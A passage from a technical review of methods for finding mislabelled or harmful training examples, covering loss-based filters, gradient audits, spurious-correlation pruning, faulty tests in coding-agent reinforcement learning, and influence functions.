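3. Give each example the label of the other class whose average pattern it most resembles, and compute its pattern again.
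4. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

This works because the gradient depends partly on what the picture activates in the network and partly on the label. When a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the combination is typical of neither cats nor dogs. Changing the label to "cat" makes it typical of cats. On the noisiest human labels, the audit still had an AUC of 0.965 after 40 epochs.

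The researchers then removed the flagged examples and trained again. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average and by up to 47 points. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points in either direction. For 11 of these settings, they also compared other ways of choosing what to remove:

| Examples removed | Share of them with wrong labels | Average test accuracy |
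|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3% |
| Highest loss after training | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Flagged by confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| Flagged by the gradient audit | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Confident learning did as well as the audit, but it needed four more training runs. With no noise added to the labels, the audit flagged 0.2% of CIFAR-10 and 1.0% of CIFAR-100, while confident learning flagged 0.3% and 4.6%. Retraining without the examples the audit flagged changed accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

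The audit still misses many wrong labels. In a version of CIFAR-100 where human labellers got about 40% of the labels wrong, it found fewer than half of the errors, partly because the labellers had often confused similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. The audit was also weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72, though using the loss did worse there, at 0.56.

These are good results for a detector of wrong labels, which should flag little clean data. As a result, the audit also leaves a correctly labelled training set almost unchanged, including any shortcut in it. A consistent example has the features typical of its class, so there is no reason for the audit to flag it. Li and colleagues did not test the audit on data with a known shortcut, so it is not known whether it would flag conflicting examples.

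### The filter step in the two-feature example

After one gradient step in the two-feature example, the loss is about 0.016 on each of the 900 consistent examples and 3.14 on each of the 100 conflicting ones. If someone suspects that 10% of the labels are wrong and drops the 10% of examples with the highest loss, they delete every example that contradicts the shortcut, even though all the labels are correct.

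If we retrain the classifier from scratch on the remaining 900 examples, the spurious weight is exactly three times the core weight after every step, because the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature and always agrees with it. A new conflicting example has a margin of w_core − 9w_core = −8w_core, so the classifier gets it wrong however long it trains. Without the filter, ten steps were enough to classify all 1,000 examples correctly.

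After ten steps, the average training loss is 0.004 on the filtered data, compared with 0.11 on the full set. Someone who judged the cleaning by this loss would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The other scores lead to the same decision if they are computed early in training. After one step, EL2N is 0.02 on the consistent examples and 1.35 on the conflicting ones. If the held-out predictions for confident learning come from models also trained for one step, the threshold for each class is 89%. These models give each conflicting example a 96% probability of belonging to the other class, so confident learning flags all 100 and none of the rest. After ten steps, that probability drops to 47% and confident learning flags nothing.

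The AUM takes longer to recover because it averages over training. Over the first ten steps, it is 3.0 for consistent examples and −1.0 for conflicting ones, even though the classifier classifies both kinds correctly by the end.

Adding a few wrong labels to the example, too few to change the weights noticeably, brings out both kinds of failure. These are the values after one step:

| Label | Shortcut points to | Margin | Loss | A filter that drops high losses |
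|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The given label | 4.1 | 0.016 | Keeps it |
| Correct | The other label | −3.1 | 3.14 | Drops it |
| Wrong | The given label | 3.1 | 0.04 | Keeps it |
| Wrong | The other label | −4.1 | 4.12 | Drops it |

The outcome here depends on whether the shortcut agrees with the given label, and whether the label is correct makes little difference. The filter misses a landbird photographed over water and mislabelled "waterbird" (third row). It drops a correctly labelled landbird over water (second row). A filter that drops high-confidence examples would start with the consistent ones instead. It would remove mislabelled examples of the third kind soon afterwards, but only because they also fit the shortcut. An adversary can exploit the same gap deliberately by building correctly labelled examples that do harm.

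A similar problem arises with rare classes, for which researchers have a partial remedy. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that small-loss selection, confident learning and AUM all turn a model's predictions into a score for how far to trust each label. If the model does worse on some part of the data, correct labels there get low scores too.

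In one made-up dataset, one class had only 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten least trusted examples all came from the rare class, so at least five of them were correctly labelled. Calibrating a model means adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right on held-out data. After calibration, the ten least trusted examples came from both classes. Calibration also improved the detection of wrong labels in tests on 19 text and tabular datasets.

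Even after calibration, the filter would remove the conflicting examples first. Suppose the held-out data has the same mix as the training set. Isotonic regression, a standard calibration method, would raise the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 4% to 50% for conflicting examples and from 98% to 100% for consistent ones, so the conflicting examples would still score lower.

### When the shortcut decides the loss

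Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that the worked example is a case of something more general. Let α be the share of consistent examples in the training set. Let β^c and β^s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, meaning how much a training step on one example changes the output on another through that feature. The theorem applies when

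$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

The spurious feature has to be stronger than the core one, even after allowing for the examples on which it predicts the wrong label. If it is, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 on every consistent example and above log 2 on every conflicting one. A classifier that gives both labels the same probability has a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), which is roughly the loss when training starts.

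The proof compares how fast the margins grow at the start:

$$\text{consistent: }\ \frac{\beta^{c}+\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{conflicting: }\ \frac{\beta^{c}-\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

The factor 2α − 1 appears because consistent and conflicting examples push the spurious part in opposite directions, as in the worked example. If the condition holds, the second expression is negative, so the loss on conflicting examples rises when training begins.

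For a linear classifier, a feature's strength is the square of its size, so the two strengths in the worked example are 1 and 9. With α = 0.9, the formulas give 4.1 and −3.1, the exact margins after the first step. For features of these sizes, the condition holds when more than about 56% of the examples are consistent. The loss on the conflicting examples stays above log 2 for nine steps.

The theorem covers only an initial period and gives no general figure for how long that period lasts. It uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes extremely wide networks whose features hardly change during training. It also assumes the network consists of two separate parts, one for each feature, and that each feature is equally strong in every example. Real networks mix their features, and some birds are easier to recognise than others.

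Fazla and Hashemi relax the last assumption in a second version, where the loss on a conflicting example rises only if its own spurious feature is strong enough compared with its core feature. A waterbird on land could therefore keep a low loss if the bird is very clear or the background is faint.

In another respect, the condition is stricter than necessary, because a filter that drops a fixed share of the data depends only on how the losses rank. By the formulas above, the margin grows faster on consistent examples when these are the majority and every example has the same feature strengths. If the two features in the worked example were the same size, the condition would fail, and the margins after one step would be 0.9 on consistent examples and 0.1 on conflicting ones. The classifier would already classify every example correctly, but dropping the 10% with the highest loss would still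 remove all the conflicting examples.

Fazla and Hashemi conclude that the problem affects any score that rises with the loss, including the current loss, the average loss over training, AUM (where a low value counts as suspicious), EL2N and the size of the gradient. Each score gives an example a single number, so it cannot distinguish a bird that is hard to recognise from a familiar bird in an unusual place. They argue that the spurious feature affects these scores throughout training, but their theorem proves this only for the start. As further evidence, they computed EL2N scores for Waterbirds images with and without the backgrounds. The scores changed considerably, and a common-looking bird could score higher than an unusual one because of its background.

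### Scoring the bird and the background separately

Their remedy gives each example two scores, one for each kind of feature, without using any labels for the background. It works in two stages:

1. Train a network that is meant to rely on the shortcut. After each epoch, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly the consistent ones. An example's average loss over this stage is its spurious score.
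2. Freeze that network and train a second one, adding the logarithms of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second network's outputs, much as in memorisation-aware training. An example's average loss over this stage is its core score.

As a check, Fazla and Hashemi compared the core scores with scores from a network shown only the birds. For the 100 images that the method rated as having the hardest birds, the two sets of scores were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 (1 would mean they were proportional).

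The method chooses a smaller training set by first splitting the examples into those with high and low spurious scores. It takes examples from the high group, which should be mostly conflicting, until it has all of them or reaches its quota, then fills any remaining places from the low group. If the quota is large, it picks the examples with the easiest core features, on the theory that a consistent example does most harm when its background is easy to recognise and its bird is hard to recognise. If the quota is small, it samples across the whole range of core scores, because the easy ones alone would have too little variety.

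They used this to select 10% of the training data from Waterbirds and three other image datasets with shortcuts, and then trained an ordinary network on the selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | Waterbirds | cMNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
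| 10% with the lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Random 10% with equal groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |

The two rows for EL2N show directly how a loss-based filter affects a shortcut. Keeping the examples with the smallest errors was worse than random selection on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, keeping those with the largest errors beat training on all the data. But that rule is not safe either, because it did much worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. High-error examples can include conflicting ones, but also pictures that are hard for other reasons.

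The two-stage method beat training on all the data on every dataset, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the core scores. Waterbirds has about 240 conflicting training images, so a selection of roughly 480 can include nearly all of them and still be half consistent. The last row of the table shows the effect of balance alone, using a random selection balanced with group labels, which the two-stage method does not need. This selection did about as well as the two-stage method on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. The two-stage method was clearly better on the other two datasets, though the balanced selection's results on cMNIST varied a lot between runs.

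There was also a price on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On UrbanCars-B, it rose from 83.3% to 86.9%.

### Pass rates and training reward for coding agents

Difficult examples are also confused with wrongly labelled ones in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. For example, a coding agent reads a description of a software problem, writes a fix, and earns a reward if the fix passes hidden tests. The tests serve as labels, but they can reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one.

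Developers often filter such tasks by pass rate, letting the model try each task several times and dropping those it never solves. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what this removes from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix. The researchers counted a test as faulty only after it had rejected an alternative fix that one of these models had written and judged reasonable.

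In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks therefore removes many faulty ones, just as dropping high-loss examples removes many wrong labels.

The faulty tasks that a pass-rate filter removes mostly had little effect on training. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Never-solved tasks with faulty tests made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts, but only 0.9% of the groups that affected the model. Sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests made up 19.5% of the groups that affected the model, and a pass-rate filter keeps all of these tasks.

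In one such task, the description required a warning about an outdated feature but did not give its wording. The hidden tests required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence received a reward. Training then favoured guessing the sentence over solving the problem.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each. These are the shares of held-out tasks that it then solved at the first attempt:

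| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited tasks were as hard for the model as the original ones, so an easier training set does not explain the gain. The evidence is still limited because results from individual runs on the original and audited tasks overlap on each benchmark.

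These experiments concern wrong rewards, so they are evidence about missed labelling errors, not about harmful examples with correct labels. They also show why high training reward is a poor guide to data quality. The set without never-solved tasks had the highest training reward but the smallest average gain on the two benchmarks. In another set, Zhang and colleagues added stricter tests to 143 of the audited tasks to catch wrong fixes. Training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 percentage points, with no detectable change on the benchmarks. Training reward comes from the same tests whose quality is in question, so a set with worse tests can have a higher reward.

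## Are the harmful examples easy or hard to learn?

Consistent examples seem to do most harm when their core feature is hard to learn, and whether a model finds these examples easy depends on the strength of the spurious feature. A strong shortcut lowers the loss on consistent examples first, so harmful examples can be among those the model finds easy. Two papers from 2020, by overlapping teams at the Allen Institute for AI, gave evidence for looking for harmful examples among the easy ones, but later experiments complicate that approach.

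### Keeping what is hard to predict

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a language model called RoBERTa-large and recorded the probability it gave to each training example's label after every epoch. They call the mean of these probabilities the example's confidence, and their standard deviation its variability:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

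Here E is the number of epochs and p_e is the probability after epoch e. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and they make up most of each dataset. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability because the model's prediction keeps changing during training.

The researchers then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. One of their datasets was WinoGrande, which consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences that call for common sense. They also tested these models on WSC, a similar set that other researchers had written independently:

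| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave better results on WSC than training on all of it, which suggests that some of the other examples did harm there. But the model still needed some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17%, it did no better than guessing. It learned once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

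The hard region also contained many labelling errors. Two of the researchers rechecked a sample of examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, they found that 67% of the examples flagged by a simple confidence-based detector were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it had not flagged. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

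Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, went further and treated predictability itself as a sign of a spurious feature. Their method, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Train a network on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the network to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
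3. Score each example by the share of these held-out predictions that were right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and go back to step 2. Stop when too few examples score above a threshold, or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

To check that AFLite removes shortcuts, they generated points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label. After filtering, a linear classifier could no longer do the task well, but a more flexible one still could. In one version, some of the points with extra features had wrong labels. AFLite removed most of these mislabelled points too, presumably because their extra features matched the wrong labels.

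AFLite cut the SNLI training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained a model on the remaining pairs and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and similar cues. On three kinds of pair where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3%, and from 21.7% to 38.5%, compared with a model trained on the full dataset. A model trained on a random subset of the same size did worse than the full-dataset model on all three. Results on broader tests were mixed.

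AFLite did less well on images. Le Bras and colleagues used it to filter ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, down to 40% of its size, and tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The best network had an accuracy of 10.4% after training on the filtered images, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% of ImageNet and 20.6% after training on all of it.

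AFLite removes predictable examples regardless of what makes them predictable. When the researchers filtered SNLI more strictly, human accuracy on the remaining pairs was 77.8%, down from 88.1% on the original ones. They acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are simply easy. For instance, the label of a clear waterbird photograph can be predicted from the bird itself, so removing the photograph does not weaken a shortcut based on the background.

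### Datasets where the easy examples did better

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested selection by difficulty on ten datasets with known spurious features. They found that EL2N, the early-training error score, helps predict whether an example conflicts with the shortcut. In one version of UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars, the spurious feature is an object near the car. In the easiest tenth of the data, this feature was 2.0 times as common in its own class as in the selected data as a whole. The ratio was 1.92 for a random tenth and 1.54 for the hardest tenth.

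Fewer consistent examples did not always mean a better model. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, chosen by EL2N or at random:

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
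| CelebA (blond hair) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On MultiNLI, training on the hardest examples also lowered average accuracy from 78.8% to 61.5%, so the model had trouble learning the task itself. Fazla and Hashemi saw the same problem when they kept only the hardest 10% of MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. Average accuracy was below 60% on both, whereas training on random selections gave 82% on MetaShift and 76% on UrbanCars-B.

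The result for CelebA needs a different explanation, because training on the hardest 40% gave high average accuracy (94.9%) and training on the easiest 40% gave lower accuracy (88.0%). Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes as far as they could. Only about 15% of CelebA's training images show blond people, so every 40% selection must have contained all of them, including the blond men. The selections differed only in which non-blond people they kept. The hardest of those probably include many whose hair is almost blond. Removing them would make a model more likely to classify people as blond, which would improve accuracy on blond men but cause errors on non-blond people. This explanation would fit both accuracy figures, but the experiment did not test it.

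### A line on a hundred images

All these experiments measure the difficulty of a whole example, which depends on both the core feature and the spurious one. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) separated the two by measuring each image's difficulty before adding a spurious feature.

They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed its error on each training image after ten epochs, using the same formula as EL2N. They then picked one class and drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 of its 5,000 images. No other training image had a line, and they changed no labels. After training a new network on this data, they added the line to every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

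The network made almost none of these mistakes when the lines were on the 100 easiest images (0.2% of the training set), but it made the mistake on nearly every image when they were on the 100 hardest. Widening the line did not make the easy images harmful, and even the narrowest line made the hard ones harmful. When Mulchandani and Kim put the line on images of intermediate difficulty, the mistakes rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

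The network learned the line early in training, whether the images were easy or hard. With easy images, the mistakes were common in the first half of training and then nearly disappeared, but with hard images they stayed as common or became more common.

The factor σ(−m) in the two-feature classifier's gradient, which shrinks as the margin m grows, suggests why. Suppose the core weight has reached 4 and the spurious weight is still zero. An easy image, whose core feature has size 1, then has a margin of 4 and a factor of 0.018. A hard image, whose core feature has size 0.1, has a margin of 0.4 and a factor of 0.40. If both images have the line, the hard one raises the spurious weight 22 times as much at the next step. The classifier already fits the easy image without the line, but the hard image still has a large loss that the line can reduce.

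The hardest images in a dataset often include mislabelled ones, so wrong labels could explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. The gradient audit described earlier flagged 0.2% of CIFAR-10, about ten images per class. Even if all ten were among the 100 hardest images of the chosen class, most of the 100 would be correctly labelled. Mulchandani and Kim did not report checking the labels.

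The researchers repeated the experiment on text. They removed every example with a negation word from MultiNLI, which left 191,504 sentence pairs. They then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions and tested the model on pairs from the other two classes that also ended in "never". Worst-group accuracy was 67.42% without the word in training, 55.22% when it was on the easiest contradictions, and 1.04% when it was on the hardest. Even the easiest examples therefore lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, although the researchers conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations.

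Their third test used a shortcut already in the photographs. They used CelebA to build a training set for telling men from women, made up of 5,000 women without eyeglasses, 2,500 men without them and 2,500 men with them. The network learned to treat eyeglasses as a sign that someone was a man, and often misclassified women who wore them.

Removing the hardest 10% of the men with eyeglasses, about 250 images, greatly raised accuracy on women with eyeglasses and hardly affected overall accuracy. Removing the easiest 97% did not help. That would have left only about 75 images of men with eyeglasses, so a few hard examples were enough for the model to learn the shortcut. If harm is defined by comparing two trained models, the 250 hard images were harmful as a set, while the easy ones mostly were not.

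### Strong and weak signals

These results do not show where the harmful examples would rank by loss in a real dataset. The ranking in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from images without the line, but a real dataset already contains the spurious feature, which can change the ranking.

Mulchandani and Kim distinguish two regimes. In the strong-signal regime, the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core feature, and it affects the losses so much that they can be used to identify the examples that have it. In the weak-signal regime, the spurious feature is not much easier to learn, and the losses can't be used this way. Eyeglasses are a weak signal. Even though half the men wore them, the network's accuracy early in training was too similar on men with and without eyeglasses to separate the two groups.

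Some made-up margins show the difference. Suppose that early in training, an easy core feature adds 3 to an example's margin and a hard one adds 0.3. A strong spurious feature adds another 3.6, and a weak one adds 0.3. The losses are then:

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Loss if the spurious feature is strong | Loss if it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Present | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Hard | Present | 0.02 | 0.44 |
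| Easy | Absent | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard | Absent | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The second row shows the harmful kind of example. If the spurious feature is strong, this example has a lower loss than an easy example without the feature. If the feature is weak, the example stays among those with the highest loss.

Mulchandani and Kim found this pattern when they put lines on random CIFAR-10 images, both easy and hard. With a strong signal, almost all the images with a line fell in the easier half of the ranking, and the network misclassified 58.0% of the test images. With a weak signal, the network misclassified only 13.76%, but the images with a line were spread evenly across the ranking, so their rank did not help identify them.

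Waterbirds is in the strong-signal regime, and MultiNLI is too, to a lesser degree. The easiest quarter of MultiNLI's examples contained almost half of those with the spurious feature, while the hardest quarter contained 15%.

Mulchandani and Kim therefore propose a different rule for each regime. If the signal is weak, they remove the hardest examples of every class, without needing to know which ones have the spurious feature. This improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses. On Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes, a network often mistook dog sleds for skis because both tend to appear with snow, trees and people. It made this mistake less often after the researchers removed a small share of the hardest images.

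The same rule would backfire with a strong spurious signal, because it would mostly remove conflicting examples, such as waterbirds on land. Mulchandani and Kim instead use group labels to find the examples with the spurious feature, then remove the hardest ones. Within such a group, the background lowers every loss by a similar amount, so differences in loss mostly reflect how hard the bird is to recognise. Loss alone would not identify these examples, because a hard bird on a matching background can have the same loss as an easy bird on a neutral one.

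Group labels are expensive if a person has to inspect every example. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, reduced this work by ranking images according to how strongly spurious features appear in them. They took a network trained to resist small changes to its inputs, which makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each ImageNet class, people looked at the images that most activated each of the five most important features, and decided whether the feature was core or spurious. An image's spuriosity is its average activation on the spurious features, after adjusting each feature for its mean and spread within the class:

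$$\mathrm{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, and r_i(x) is the activation of feature i on image x. The annotators found 630 spurious features across 357 classes. All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on images with low spuriosity. The ranking does not use the loss, so an image's place does not change just because its core feature is hard to learn. However, the ranking depends on people recognising the spurious features.

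### The results with group labels

Mulchandani and Kim tested their strong-signal rule on the standard versions of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, comparing it with ordinary training and with two methods that also use group labels, group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR). Group DRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, while DFR retrains only a network's last layer, using data with groups of equal size.

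| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Removing hard examples with the spurious feature | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Pruning raised worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10 on MultiNLI. Mean accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the original training data, fell by 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on MultiNLI. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is possible without such a fall, since DFR achieved nearly the same worst-group accuracy with a mean of 97.0%.

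The MultiNLI result is better evidence that difficulty matters. Removing the hardest examples containing negation words raised worst-group accuracy, but removing the easiest did not, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from having fewer examples with the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes the same size, and pruning the common groups brings all four groups closer in size. Fazla and Hashemi's random but balanced selection showed that balance alone can have a large effect on this dataset. Some of the gain may also have come from removing wrong labels. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird and placed on water would count as a consistent example whose core feature is very hard to learn, so the rule would probably remove it.

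Dharmasiri and colleagues provide related evidence from small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C. They took the same number of examples from each group but varied their difficulty. Choosing the hardest examples in every group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Their selection also made the conflicting examples harder, so the result does not show which kind of example caused any drop in accuracy. They note that the hardest examples can also be mislabelled or too unusual to be useful.

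### Sexism detection

When a dataset has few examples of one class, the same phrases can appear in easy examples of that class and hard examples of the other. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a collection of 8,272 non-sexist and 1,269 sexist texts. Some of the non-sexist texts were counterfactuals, which people had made by changing a few words of a sexist text to stop models from relying on particular words.

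The researchers used EL2N and a second score, pointwise V-information (PVI). PVI compares two models, one trained on the texts and one trained on the labels alone:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x,y)=\log_2 g'(y\mid x)-\log_2 g(y\mid\varnothing)$$

Here g′ receives the text as input and g does not. A high score means the text makes the label easy to predict. To look for shortcuts, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues fitted a grammar to the texts and found the phrase patterns most strongly associated with the sexist label. "Women should" was one of them, though each pattern by itself was only weak evidence for the label.

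Sexist texts with these patterns were slightly easier than sexist texts overall, with a mean EL2N of 0.74 compared with 0.79. Non-sexist texts with the patterns were harder than average (0.30 compared with 0.13), and many of the hardest were counterfactuals that still contained the telltale phrases. The sexist texts with the patterns are consistent with the shortcut and the non-sexist ones conflict with it, so a strong signal would produce these differences.

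The researchers then removed 30% of each class and trained a BERT language model on the rest. They tested it on two other collections, EXIST and EDOS, using macro-F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight:

| Texts removed, ranked by EL2N | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Random | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Easy sexist, easy non-sexist | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Hard sexist, easy non-sexist | 36.9 | 50.5 |
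| Easy sexist, hard non-sexist | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| Hard sexist, hard non-sexist | 52.8 | 59.3 |

Removing hard non-sexist texts helped, whichever sexist texts were removed with them, while removing easy non-sexist texts hurt. The results therefore give little evidence that the easy sexist texts, where the shortcut fits the label, were the harmful ones.

The improvement from removing conflicting examples is more surprising, because these examples should correct a shortcut. A possible explanation is that the original model rarely recognised sexism, since it scored 40.5 on EXIST, where a model that called every text non-sexist would score about 34. Removing non-sexist texts that resemble sexist ones would make the model more likely to answer "sexist". A stronger link between phrases like "women should" and sexism could then raise the score, as long as the link also held in the test data. On HateCheck,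 a set of handwritten test cases, none of the changes was statistically significant. The study covers only one training dataset, so the results may differ on other tasks.

### What a loss threshold can catch

When the spurious signal is strong, filtering out examples with high or low loss does not single out the harmful ones. A filter that drops high-loss examples removes conflicting examples and keeps most of the consistent ones with hard core features. On MultiNLI, a filter that dropped the hardest quarter would still keep 85% of the examples with the spurious feature. A filter that drops low-loss examples starts with the consistent ones whose core features are easy, which seem to do the least harm. It may have to remove much of the dataset before reaching the consistent examples with hard core features.

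When the signal is weak, a filter that drops high-loss examples can catch the harmful ones, as it did with the eyeglasses. It also removes mislabelled examples and any rare examples that the model needs. The losses have to be measured early in training, as they do for finding wrong labels. Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty after one to ten epochs, depending on the dataset.

Choosing between these filters requires knowing how strong the spurious feature is. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem gives a condition under which this feature dominates the early losses, but the condition depends on feature strengths that are usually unknown. If the losses show no clear division, the spurious feature could be weak or absent.

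The two 2025 papers on pruning give opposite advice to people who do not know what the spurious feature is. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping the most difficult examples if the selection is large enough, while Mulchandani and Kim recommend removing them. Each rule worked on some datasets, so a user would need a test set with group labels, or some other evidence about the spurious feature, to choose between them.

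## What do influence estimates find and miss?

A loss threshold filters examples only by how well the model fits them. Influence estimates approximate how each example changes the model's predictions on other examples. They are computed from one or a few trained models, which avoids retraining without each example in turn.

### The influence function

The standard method comes from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They adapted a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with a large effect on a regression. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and let g_T be the average gradient over a set of target examples. The derivation has five steps:

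1. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. Call the resulting change in the parameters Δ.
2. The original parameters minimise the average loss, so its gradient there is zero. After a small move Δ, that gradient is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes in each direction.
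3. The new parameters are also at a minimum, so HΔ + εg_z must be about zero. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z.
4. A small move changes the target loss by about g_T · Δ.
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n.

Putting these together, the change in the target loss L_T from removing z is

$$L_T(\text{without }z)-L_T(\text{with }z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_T^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

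The score of a training example z is g_T⊤H⁻¹g_z. A positive score means that removing z would raise the target loss, so z is helpful, and a negative score means that z is harmful. Papers use different sign conventions and measure different quantities. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its own prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

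The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples. If they strongly constrain the parameters in some direction, z cannot move the model far in that direction. Koh and Liang show the effect of H⁻¹ on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 is estimated to be helpful for recognising a given 7, and every image of a 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of the images estimated to be harmful are 7s once H⁻¹ is included.

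Self-influence uses the same formula with z as its own target. It estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model were trained without z. It shows how unusual an example is, but because it is normally positive, it cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 spam and non-spam emails. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

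Estimating influence on a target can also reveal harmful examples that are correctly labelled. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned had strongly negative scores, and the fourth had a strongly positive one.

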